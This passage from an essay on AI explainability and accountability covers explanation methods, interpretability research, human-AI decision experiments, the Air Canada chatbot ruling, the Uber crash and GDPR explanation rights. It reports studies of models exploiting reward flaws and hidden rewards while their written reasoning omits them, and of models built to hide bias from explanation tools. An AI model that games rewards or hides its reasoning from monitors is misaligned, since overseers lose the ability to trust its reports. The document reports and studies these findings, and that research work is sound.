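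Explanations can help with such an audit if someone collects enough of them. A list of everyone's attributions would show a cluster of people with −9 for postcode. But a single summary, such as the average size of the postcode's contribution, could hide the cluster again. That average is only 1.8 points, because the contribution is 1 point in size for nine applicants in ten, so the postcode might look trivial on a chart of the most important inputs.

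*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a dishonest developer could hide a model's racial bias from both explanation methods. LIME and SHAP probe a model with artificial cases that often look unlike real ones. The researchers built models that judged real people by race but treated cases they detected as artificial innocuously, so the explanations often cited a harmless feature instead of race. The trick worked better against LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case, than against SHAP. An auditor who relies on a developer's explanation tool should therefore also test the model on realistic applications.

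### Models that people can read

In an inherently interpretable model, the explanation and the model are the same thing. The loan formula and a short decision tree are both examples. A more flexible kind, the generalised additive model, replaces each fixed weight with a curve. The bank might learn that extra income helps a great deal up to 40 thousand and hardly at all after 80 thousand. It can print one curve for each input, and the score is the sum of the curves' heights at the applicant's values.

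An additive model's curves are faithful by construction, so researchers do not have to test whether they match the model. They have more reason to test whether a readable model predicts well enough. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty datasets of rows and columns, like a bank's records. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This considerably weakens a bank's claim that it had to use a neural network for ordinary loan applications, though the bank might still have unusual data for which the general result does not hold.

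Some models are less readable than they appear. A concept bottleneck model first estimates features with human names, such as whether a mole has an irregular edge, and then makes a diagnosis from those estimates alone. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues found in 2021 that the estimates can carry information about the input that their names do not convey. An estimate of 0.7 for "irregular edge" might partly encode skin colour, in which case the label would not fully describe the number a dermatologist sees. Faithfulness therefore does need testing for this type of model.

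Readable models also don't exist for every task. Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for important decisions instead of explaining black boxes, and Leonelli accepts Rudin's criticism of post-hoc methods. But Leonelli observes that when Rudin wrote, institutions could usually choose between the two, and that "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". A bank that only needs to score income and debt still has that choice. If it wants a system to read letters and bank statements, it needs another way to find out what the system does with them.

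### Looking inside neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network by identifying parts inside it, working out what each one computes and tracing how they combine to produce an output. Researchers usually test a proposed explanation by changing the network. If they think a part carries information about an applicant's debts, they can switch it off or alter it and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

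For years, a major obstacle to understanding neural networks was that individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. The second model was easier to interpret, but it only approximated the network they wanted to understand.

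Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks researchers misread the evidence. In the image model that did most to establish the old view, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Ordinary improvements to the architecture raised that share to 99 to 100%, without any change to the model's size or training data.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same company, tested this optimism on a language model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations each time the model processed text increased its prediction error by only 2.9%, which suggests that relatively few neurons matter much at any one moment. AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of what each one does. Using only a description, another model could distinguish passages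 that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy.

The researchers also removed neurons and replaced their activity with values simulated from the descriptions. In the range where the neurons fire strongly, this reversed 73% of the maximum damage that their procedure could have reversed. Agents could write passages that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of ten billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

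This is stronger evidence than a collection of attractive examples, because a false description would fail such tests. But the 95% figure makes the descriptions look somewhat better than they are, because random text rarely has anything to do with what a neuron responds to. A mention of Colorado is easier to tell apart from a recipe than from a mention of Utah. The bigger problem is that describing neurons doesn't explain a decision. An auditor with an accurate description of every neuron would still have to work out how thousands of them together led to a refusal.

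Two leading laboratories have become less ambitious about closing that gap. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards solving particular safety problems and measuring progress by results. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but Lindsey now considers a complete account difficult to achieve and prefers work that could improve safety within 18 months. Lindsey thinks translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some monitors on this method, but the translations are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line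 of defence.

### Translating internal activity into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a translation works. As a language model reads or writes, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and another copy learns to turn *z* back into an activation *ĥ*. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² small. The idea is that if the second copy can rebuild the activation from the description, the description must contain information about the activation. The trained pairs recovered 60 to 80% of the variation in the original activations.

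This objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, and then tested the descriptions in other ways. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description at the end of that line already mentioned "rabbit", which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines made little sense.

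The researchers also looked for independent evidence of what the descriptions mentioned. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions referred to the user as a Russian speaker long before the model produced any Russian, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They searched the training data and found foreign-language prompts that had been translated into English while their answers remained in the original language.

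The descriptions also contain many false details. The researchers checked claims about the text the model had been reading, which anyone can verify, and found that broad themes were right more often than specifics. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description might give the subject correctly but name a source the passage never mentioned. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims in a given description were true. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and trusting a claim more if it recurs at several points in the text.

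This partly answers Robbins's worry about translations. People who cannot read an activation can still edit its translation and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match, or check the translation against training data. But each check takes work, and confirming one translation does not show that the next is accurate. If the bank used this method on a model that read loan files, a recurring reference to the applicant's district would be a very good reason to run an audit, but a single reference would be a poor basis for telling the applicant why the bank refused them.

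### Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

Language models can also produce explanations of their own answers. Many write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. In a loan case, these steps could look exactly like the reasons an applicant wants: the income is irregular, the repayments are large and the clean credit record does not make up for either.

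In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested how faithfully models' written reasoning reflects what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. They also trained models in environments where a scoring flaw rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in most environments they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

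Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same omission in a very simple example. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, and it always gave one. When the instructions also contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The reward did appear in their translations of the model's internal activity. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in those translations and fed the difference back into the model, it gave odd numbers more often.

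A model's explanation of its own answer can also describe a method it did not use. Anthropic researchers reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one of which estimates the sum while another determines its last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one. That explanation would justify the answer, but it would not help an engineer predict where the model's arithmetic goes wrong.

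Chains of thought can still be useful. In the hint experiments, the models could reach the suggested answer without working anything out, so they did not have to write the hint down. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that models find it much harder to hide their reasoning when a task is difficult enough to require written steps. But fewer tasks may now require written steps. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol.

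The bank can adapt the hint experiments to test a language model's explanations. It can give the model each loan file twice, with different postcodes, keep the cases in which the recommendation changes, and count how often the written reasons mention the postcode. A low count would mean that loan officers cannot rely on those reasons to reveal unfair treatment, however sensible they sound.

### Experiments on people who use explanations

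Even a faithful explanation might not help the person who reads it. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians in the United States to judge written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of the conditions correctly. Their accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions alone, and by 4.4 points when they saw the predictions and a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

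The researchers then showed the clinicians predictions from models that they had deliberately made biased. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points compared with working unaided. With heatmaps added, the drop was 9.1 points, but that improvement was not statistically significant. So the explanations did little to protect patients when the model was biased, which is when they most needed protection. The study does not rule out that other kinds of explanation would help. A plain statement that the model relied on the patient's age, for example, might have alerted clinicians better than a coloured X-ray.

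*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people who received AI advice with explanations performed better than people working alone. It found no effect from adding explanations to the advice, so the benefit apparently came from the advice itself.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. People with AI did better than people alone, by a standardised difference of 0.64, which is fairly large. But they did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23. Explanations did not significantly change this. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they mostly involved older systems, and averaging over such varied tasks could hide particular explanations that work well.

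One reason for the disappointing averages is that explanations can persuade people whether or not the advice is right. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) gave people an AI assistant that was about as accurate as they were on tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law school admission questions. The assistant improved their results, but its explanations did not improve them further and made people more likely to accept its recommendations, including wrong ones. Martens and colleagues list greater acceptance among the purposes of explanation, and a company that wanted only acceptance could call this result a success.

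Explanations by language models have a similar effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 participants, in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies. A developer who made the explanations more coherent without making the answers more accurate would therefore remove a useful warning.

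Readable models give faithful explanations, but these may not help people make better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a two-feature model with visible weights were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped. People who saw the weights were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had overloaded them.

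Someone can understand how a model calculates its output and still fail to notice that the output is wrong, though people often treat these two abilities as one. A loan officer who knew the bank's formula by heart could calculate a score of 25 for an applicant without checking whether the applicant's debt ratio was really 45 or a clerk had reversed the digits of 54.

Explanations seem to help more when they make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI assistant. When a maze was hard, an explanation that highlighted the route reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. Checking whether the highlighted route crossed a wall took less effort than finding their own way. When the maze was easy, an explanation saved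 them little effort and made little difference. For a loan officer, the equivalent would be a link from each cited reason to the document that supports it, rather than a list of twenty attributions, which would give the officer more to read and nothing to check it against.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) studied 199 people and compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think first, for instance by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. These designs reduced overreliance on the AI more than the explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. A bank that chose the design its staff preferred might therefore choose one that helps them less.

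*Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024) describes an experiment that found a problem much like the postcode one. Participants used AI recommendations to guess people's occupations from short biographies, and the explanations highlighted words that had influenced the AI. When the highlighted words were obviously connected to gender, participants overrode more of the recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. When the words seemed relevant to the job, participants accepted mistaken recommendations that matched stereotypes. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. They were responding to whether the AI's reasons looked acceptable, and a biased model can easily have reasons that do.

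Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, would respond that many explanations fail because they answer a developer's question. A nurse who sees that kidney function contributed +0.15 to a recommended change of dose does not learn why the change makes clinical sense. Meske and colleagues propose systems that adapt to the person, connect a recommendation with professional knowledge and discuss it in ordinary language. They observed and interviewed six nursing staff and interviewed six AI experts, which can show what some practitioners want but not whether they would make better decisions with such systems. The experiment by Kim and colleagues gives some reason to worry that a fluent account of why a recommendation makes sense could make a bad recommendation more convincing, especially if nobody has checked that the account matches what the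 system did.

### Consequences for the two readings

These experiments weaken the combined reading less than it might seem. Nearly all of them studied people who use AI advice and measured whether they reached the correct answer. An explanation that doesn't improve those answers can still help a rejected applicant find a mistyped income or decide how to reapply. Floridi and colleagues also wanted intelligibility so that people could find out who was responsible for a bad outcome, and an experiment on apartment prices doesn't measure whether explanations help with that.

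But the results do undermine the assumption that a system becomes intelligible once an institution supplies an explanation. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment received explanations but became little better at recognising a biased model. A defender of the combined reading should therefore ask for evidence that explanations help the people who receive them. The bank could give its loan officers past cases that include some known errors and measure how many they catch with and without the explanations. It could also ask applicants what they would change after reading their letters, then run the changed applications through the model.

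The postcode example also shows that intelligibility for individuals is not enough, even if every explanation succeeds. Each applicant could fully understand their own refusal while nobody knew about the rule. An answer to "how does it work?" has to cover how the model treats groups as well as individual files, and someone other than the applicants will usually have to provide it.

This somewhat favours the flexible reading, because a group audit finds the postcode rule without a mechanistic explanation. The evidence on faithfulness also supports it. Laboratories with full access to their own language models cannot yet give a complete account of the models' mechanisms, so it would be odd to require a mechanistic account of every decision.

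The same evidence makes the exception for black boxes harder to apply to ordinary loans. If additive models predict about as well on a bank's records, an explanation is possible, and the bank has just bought a model that doesn't offer one. The bank also can't assume that having a loan officer review each recommendation will make up for the missing explanation. Biased advice made experienced clinicians perform worse than they did without any advice, so the bank has to test the human reviewer as part of the system.

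The measures that the flexible reading accepts in place of an explanation need the same scrutiny that researchers have given to explanations. The expert group lists clear communication about a system's capabilities as one such measure, but telling people that a model is 90% accurate could encourage misplaced reliance, just as a heatmap can. A bank can test either an explanation or a substitute by planting errors among real cases and counting how many people notice them.

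## Whether anyone can be accountable for a system nobody understands

However well a bank tests its explanations, it will still make some wrong refusals, and someone has to answer for them. Floridi and colleagues thought that holding people to account for a bad outcome requires some understanding of why it arose. The flexible reading assumes that records and audits can replace much of that understanding. Both positions are hard to assess because "accountable" covers several different demands, some of which require much more knowledge than others.

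### Four things "accountable" can mean

Sometimes people only want to know whom to approach. A bank is accountable in this sense if its name is on the refusal letter and somebody there deals with complaints. Nobody has to know how the model works, as long as there is a record of who owns and runs it.

Accountability can also mean having to give reasons. The bank's managers can explain why they bought the model, how they tested it and why they refuse everyone above a certain risk without looking inside it. To explain why the model rated a particular applicant a high risk, they need an explanation that matches what the model did. That could be a counterfactual, so they do not always need a mechanistic explanation, but a log of inputs and outputs would not be enough.

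Blame depends on what people knew or should have known, and on what they could have done. An engineer who notices that a model penalises certain postcodes and does nothing deserves blame. So does a manager who deploys the model without asking whether anyone has tested it, and the manager's ignorance is part of what they are blamed for. Knowing how the model works matters for blame mostly when several people made choices that could have caused the harm and nobody knows whose choice did.

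Finally, accountable people may have to pay for the harm or repair it. Payment requires the least knowledge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some forms of legal liability require only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge and intention. Repair requires more knowledge than payment. The bank can reverse a refusal once it knows the decision was wrong, but to prevent the next one it has to know what went wrong. Otherwise it can only withdraw the model, or retrain it without knowing whether that will fix the problem.

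The claim that accountability requires understanding is therefore strongest for reasons and lasting repairs, and weakest for payment.

### A chatbot's mistake about a refund

A court may need to know little about how an AI system works to hold a company responsible for it, as a small Canadian case shows. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt looked for a flight to Toronto on Air Canada's website. The site's chatbot wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt bought tickets on that basis, but the airline refused the refund because its policy excluded requests made after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

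Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

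To succeed in a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was misleading, that it made the statement negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. None of this required explaining how the chatbot produced the statement. A screenshot proved what the chatbot had written, and the airline's webpage proved that it was wrong. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of the chatbot, and *A Word of Caution*, by the law firm McMillan, notes that the decision leaves it unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all.

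On negligence, the element where the chatbot's mechanism might be expected to matter most, Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Rivers also observed that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Separately, Air Canada offered no evidence of the normal price of a bereavement fare, and Rivers inferred that it had none that would help its case. Courts could draw the same kind of inference against a company that has no records to show what its AI system did. This would give companies a strong reason to keep records, though it would be hard on a small firm whose supplier refuses to share them.

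The case is less encouraging for refused loan applicants. Moffatt could show that the chatbot was wrong because a published policy contradicted it, but an applicant harmed by a hidden postcode rule has no such document. Liability without an explanation works when people can see the error in the output. If the error is in the grounds for the decision, somebody has to discover those grounds first.

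Air Canada's chatbot is an example of accountability without intelligibility, at least as far as the tribunal was concerned. The other combinations are also possible, and the table adds a realistic example of each:

| | Someone answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligible | A bank publishes its scoring formula and reopens refusals that applicants dispute | An anonymous author posts a debt calculator online with its formula, and nobody compensates people whom its errors mislead |
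| Not intelligible | Air Canada's chatbot, whose workings nobody explained to the tribunal | Someone under a false name runs an AI agent that keeps no logs and sends strangers fraudulent invoices |

Only the bank with the published formula clearly satisfies the combined reading. An opaque system that someone answers for could also satisfy the flexible reading, but it would need better records than one customer's screenshot.

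### Reconstructing a fatal crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, used the car's recorded data to work out what had happened. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a detailed timeline:

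| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched several times between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The system classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
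| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took the steering wheel, with the car travelling at 39 mph |

A few design choices explain most of this. Whenever the system changed its classification of an object, it discarded the record of the object's earlier movements, so it never identified that Herzberg was crossing the road. Its designers had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the system did not alert the operator. It also would not brake at full force only to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

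The timeline does not show what inside the classifier made it mistake a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. Investigators could still see the danger in a system that discarded her past movements each time it reclassified her. The findings were also good enough to guide repairs. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact.

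This is good evidence for the flexible reading, since records led to an explanation and a repair without a full account of the mechanism. But traceability worked well here in part because the system was already somewhat intelligible. Engineers had divided it into stages that people could interpret. The system classified an object, predicted its path and then planned the car's movements, storing the result of each stage. If a single neural network had turned camera images directly into steering commands, investigators might have learned much less from an equally complete recording.

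The NTSB does not assign blame, and American law bars its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. It concluded that the probable cause was that Vasquez failed to watch the road because she kept looking at her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

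Other institutions decided who would face consequences. Vanian (2018) reported in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident* that Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days of her death, on terms the family's lawyer did not reveal. The NTSB adopted its findings 20 months later, so the family did not have to wait for an explanation before settling. In March 2019, the Arizona prosecutor Sheila Polk found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable as a corporation. She did not explain this conclusion in the letter announcing it (Polk, 2019), but she recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

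Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame, partly because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

Vasquez bore some responsibility, since the NTSB thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it also described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works, and found that Uber had done too little to prevent this. The evidence covered the company's choices as well as the operator's, yet only the operator received a criminal sentence, so even good records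 of what everybody did don't ensure that prosecutors will act on them.

### The responsibility gap

Uber had chosen the rules for braking and for discarding earlier movements, so it is fairly clear who could answer for them. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias worries about machines that change their own rules. The paper starts from the usual arrangement, in which a manufacturer specifies how a machine behaves and the operator takes responsibility by using it accordingly. Someone who burns down their house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. This arrangement assumes that either the manufacturer or the operator can predict and control what the machine does.

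Matthias imagines a lift system in an office tower that learns to reduce waiting times by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes the executive miss an important meeting. Nobody programmed the lift to do this. The manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the system had changed its own parameters in response to traffic in the building. Since responsibility requires knowledge and control, Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

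The review article *Responsibility Gaps* defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign under leading theories and how much we intuitively think we should assign. It adds that these gaps can make it hard for people to get compensation, apologies or explanations.

The gap looks wider than it is because Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together. An insurer could compensate the executive's firm even if nobody had foreseen the delay. People can also foresee a kind of failure without predicting each instance. A manufacturer that knows its lifts learn by trial and error can expect some bad trials, and could limit how long anyone waits. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequately advertising their dangers, but treats this as a separate point. For the bank, it seems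 to be the main point, because the bank chose to use a model that would wrongly refuse some applicants, even though it cannot predict which ones.

Matthias's argument is more persuasive for systems that keep learning during use, because tests from before deployment may no longer describe how the system behaves. Even then, whoever lets the system keep learning can decide how often to retest it.

### Tracking and tracing

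Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want to prevent gaps in responsibility through design. They build on a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who connect moral responsibility with the ability to respond to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think an autonomous system must meet at least two conditions for people to have meaningful control over it.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. If the bank wants to lend to people who can repay, a model that penalises applicants for their address, whether or not they can repay, fails this condition. Uber's car arguably failed it too, because people had good reason to want it to avoid pedestrians wherever they crossed.

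The tracing condition requires that the outcome be traceable to at least one human in the chain of design and use who understands the system's capabilities and their own moral responsibility for what it does. Naming someone on a form is therefore not enough. A person can be present and able to press a button but lack the information or options to influence what matters. A loan officer who sees only the words "high risk" and has two minutes for each file is in roughly this position. Vasquez is a harder case because she could brake and knew that watching the road was her job, but the system gave her no warning until a fifth of a second before impact.

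Neither condition requires a mechanistic explanation, because a postcode audit can test for tracking and a manager can learn a model's limits from its results. But both require somebody to understand what the system can do, which supports a modest version of the claim that accountability needs understanding. A practical weakness of both conditions is that tests show only how a system responds to the situations someone thought to test.

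If nobody in the chain meets the tracing condition, the theory implies that people lacked meaningful control over the system when they used it. It does not identify a culprit for the harm. Those who deployed the system anyway may well be to blame for deploying it, even if they could not have foreseen that particular harm.

### When several organisations each know a part

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes how modern technology divides tasks among people and machines that affect one another, which makes it harder to tell who is responsible. AI systems often involve several organisations as well.

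Suppose the credit bureau that supplies the bank's records has little data on people who recently moved to the country. A software firm trains the model but does not check how well it works for newcomers. The bank uses the model for them anyway. A loan officer sees an applicant's excellent credit history from abroad but follows the model's recommendation to refuse. Any of these parties could have prevented the refusal.

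The problem here is that too many parties are partly responsible, rather than none. The bank can handle compensation by paying the applicant and then trying to recover the money from its suppliers, so the applicant does not have to work out who contributed what. Assigning blame and fixing the system require more information. The bank's log might show which version of the model produced the estimate, but only the software firm can say what it tested in that version, and only the bureau can say whom its records omit. If these records cannot be linked, nobody can reconstruct the whole decision, even if each organisation is fully auditable.

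AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks through many actions, make accountability harder. In May 2026, AI developers, government institutes and academics met in Singapore to discuss AI safety research. Their guidance on agents sets out ten principles, two of which resemble the two readings of explicability. Auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. Legibility means that the people who deploy, operate or use the agent, and those it affects, can understand how it made its decisions.

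If the bank let an agent handle applications, the agent might read an applicant's documents, request a credit report, get a risk estimate from another agent and send a refusal. To make this process auditable, the developers would record the inputs, each use of a tool and its result, and any available reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. They would also make any changes to the log detectable. A further principle, traceable identity, requires a record of which agent acted, for whom and with what authorisation.

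Even with thousands of entries, a log like this might not show a loan officer why the agent ignored a payslip. The guidance therefore recommends that developers present the agent's plans and choices of tools in a form reviewers can follow, not just list its actions. But a legible account that can't be audited is also risky, since an agent's clear summary of its reasoning may not match what it did. One proposal in the guidance combines a summary of the plan with the inputs and outputs of each tool, so that a reviewer can compare them.

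The guidance gives developers and deployers separate tasks under each principle. This division is closer to the combined reading than to the European expert group's exception, which allows auditability to replace an explanation.

It also warns about approval fatigue, where people who have to approve an agent's actions over and over may start doing so without looking. The log would then name a human who approved the refusal but exercised no judgement. An investigator should therefore ask how many approvals the person handled and what they could see, rather than stop at the name in the log.

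### From explanations back to human decisions

Suppose the bank has complete records and can accurately tell the applicant that their debt ratio lowered their score by 15 points. The applicant can still ask why debt should count for so much. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that explanation methods cannot answer this, because they describe how a model reached an output but don't give good reasons for it.

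A trained model gives an input a large weight because doing so made its predictions more accurate on the training data. Any justification for the weight therefore has to come from the people who chose the data, decided what counted as good performance, and balanced different kinds of error. For example, the developer of a self-driving car might accept more false alarms to miss fewer pedestrians. Uber's one-second delay was a choice about the same balance, and people can ask Uber to defend it whether or not they know how the classifier worked.

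McDermid and colleagues treat explanation methods as one part of a wider system of accountability, in which people answer for the decisions they made during development. Accident investigators, courts and insurers may need explanations, as well as users. A court might want to know why the developers thought a dataset was representative, which it could not learn from analysing the finished model.

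People can be held to account for a system that nobody understands, because they can still be asked to defend the choices they made. But those choices do not fully determine what a model learns. If a neural network that assesses applicants has learned to penalise certain postcodes, its developers may truthfully say that they never chose that. They can still answer for the data they used and for failing to test how the model treated different districts, but they cannot say whether the penalty was justified until somebody discovers it. They may also need to look inside the network to find out which other applicants it affects.

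## What the law requires of an explanation

Legislators and courts have had to settle some of the questions that the two readings leave open, including who must explain a refused loan, to whom and in how much detail. Two European Union regulations are relevant to the refusal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act of 2024 governs AI systems and the organisations that build and use them. In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before they used machine learning.

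### The dispute over a right to explanation

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, legislation authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

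Neither article mentions an explanation. Recital 71, a paragraph of the regulation's preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. Recitals guide courts in interpreting a regulation but do not create obligations on their own.

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would effectively create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied the next year that it contained no such right. The European Parliament had proposed including an explanation among the binding safeguards, but the final text mentioned it only in a recital, which suggested to them that legislators had left it out of the safeguards on purpose. They read Article 15(1)(h) as entitling people only to a general description of the system, which an organisation could write before it had made a decision about anyone. Andrew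 Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed, arguing that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, such as the right to contest a decision.

Floridi denied that the legal right to an explanation existed, and a year later he and his colleagues made intelligibility part of an ethical principle. The two positions are consistent, since he and his co-authors thought the law gave people less than they needed.

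### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered the question in a case from Vienna. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told her.

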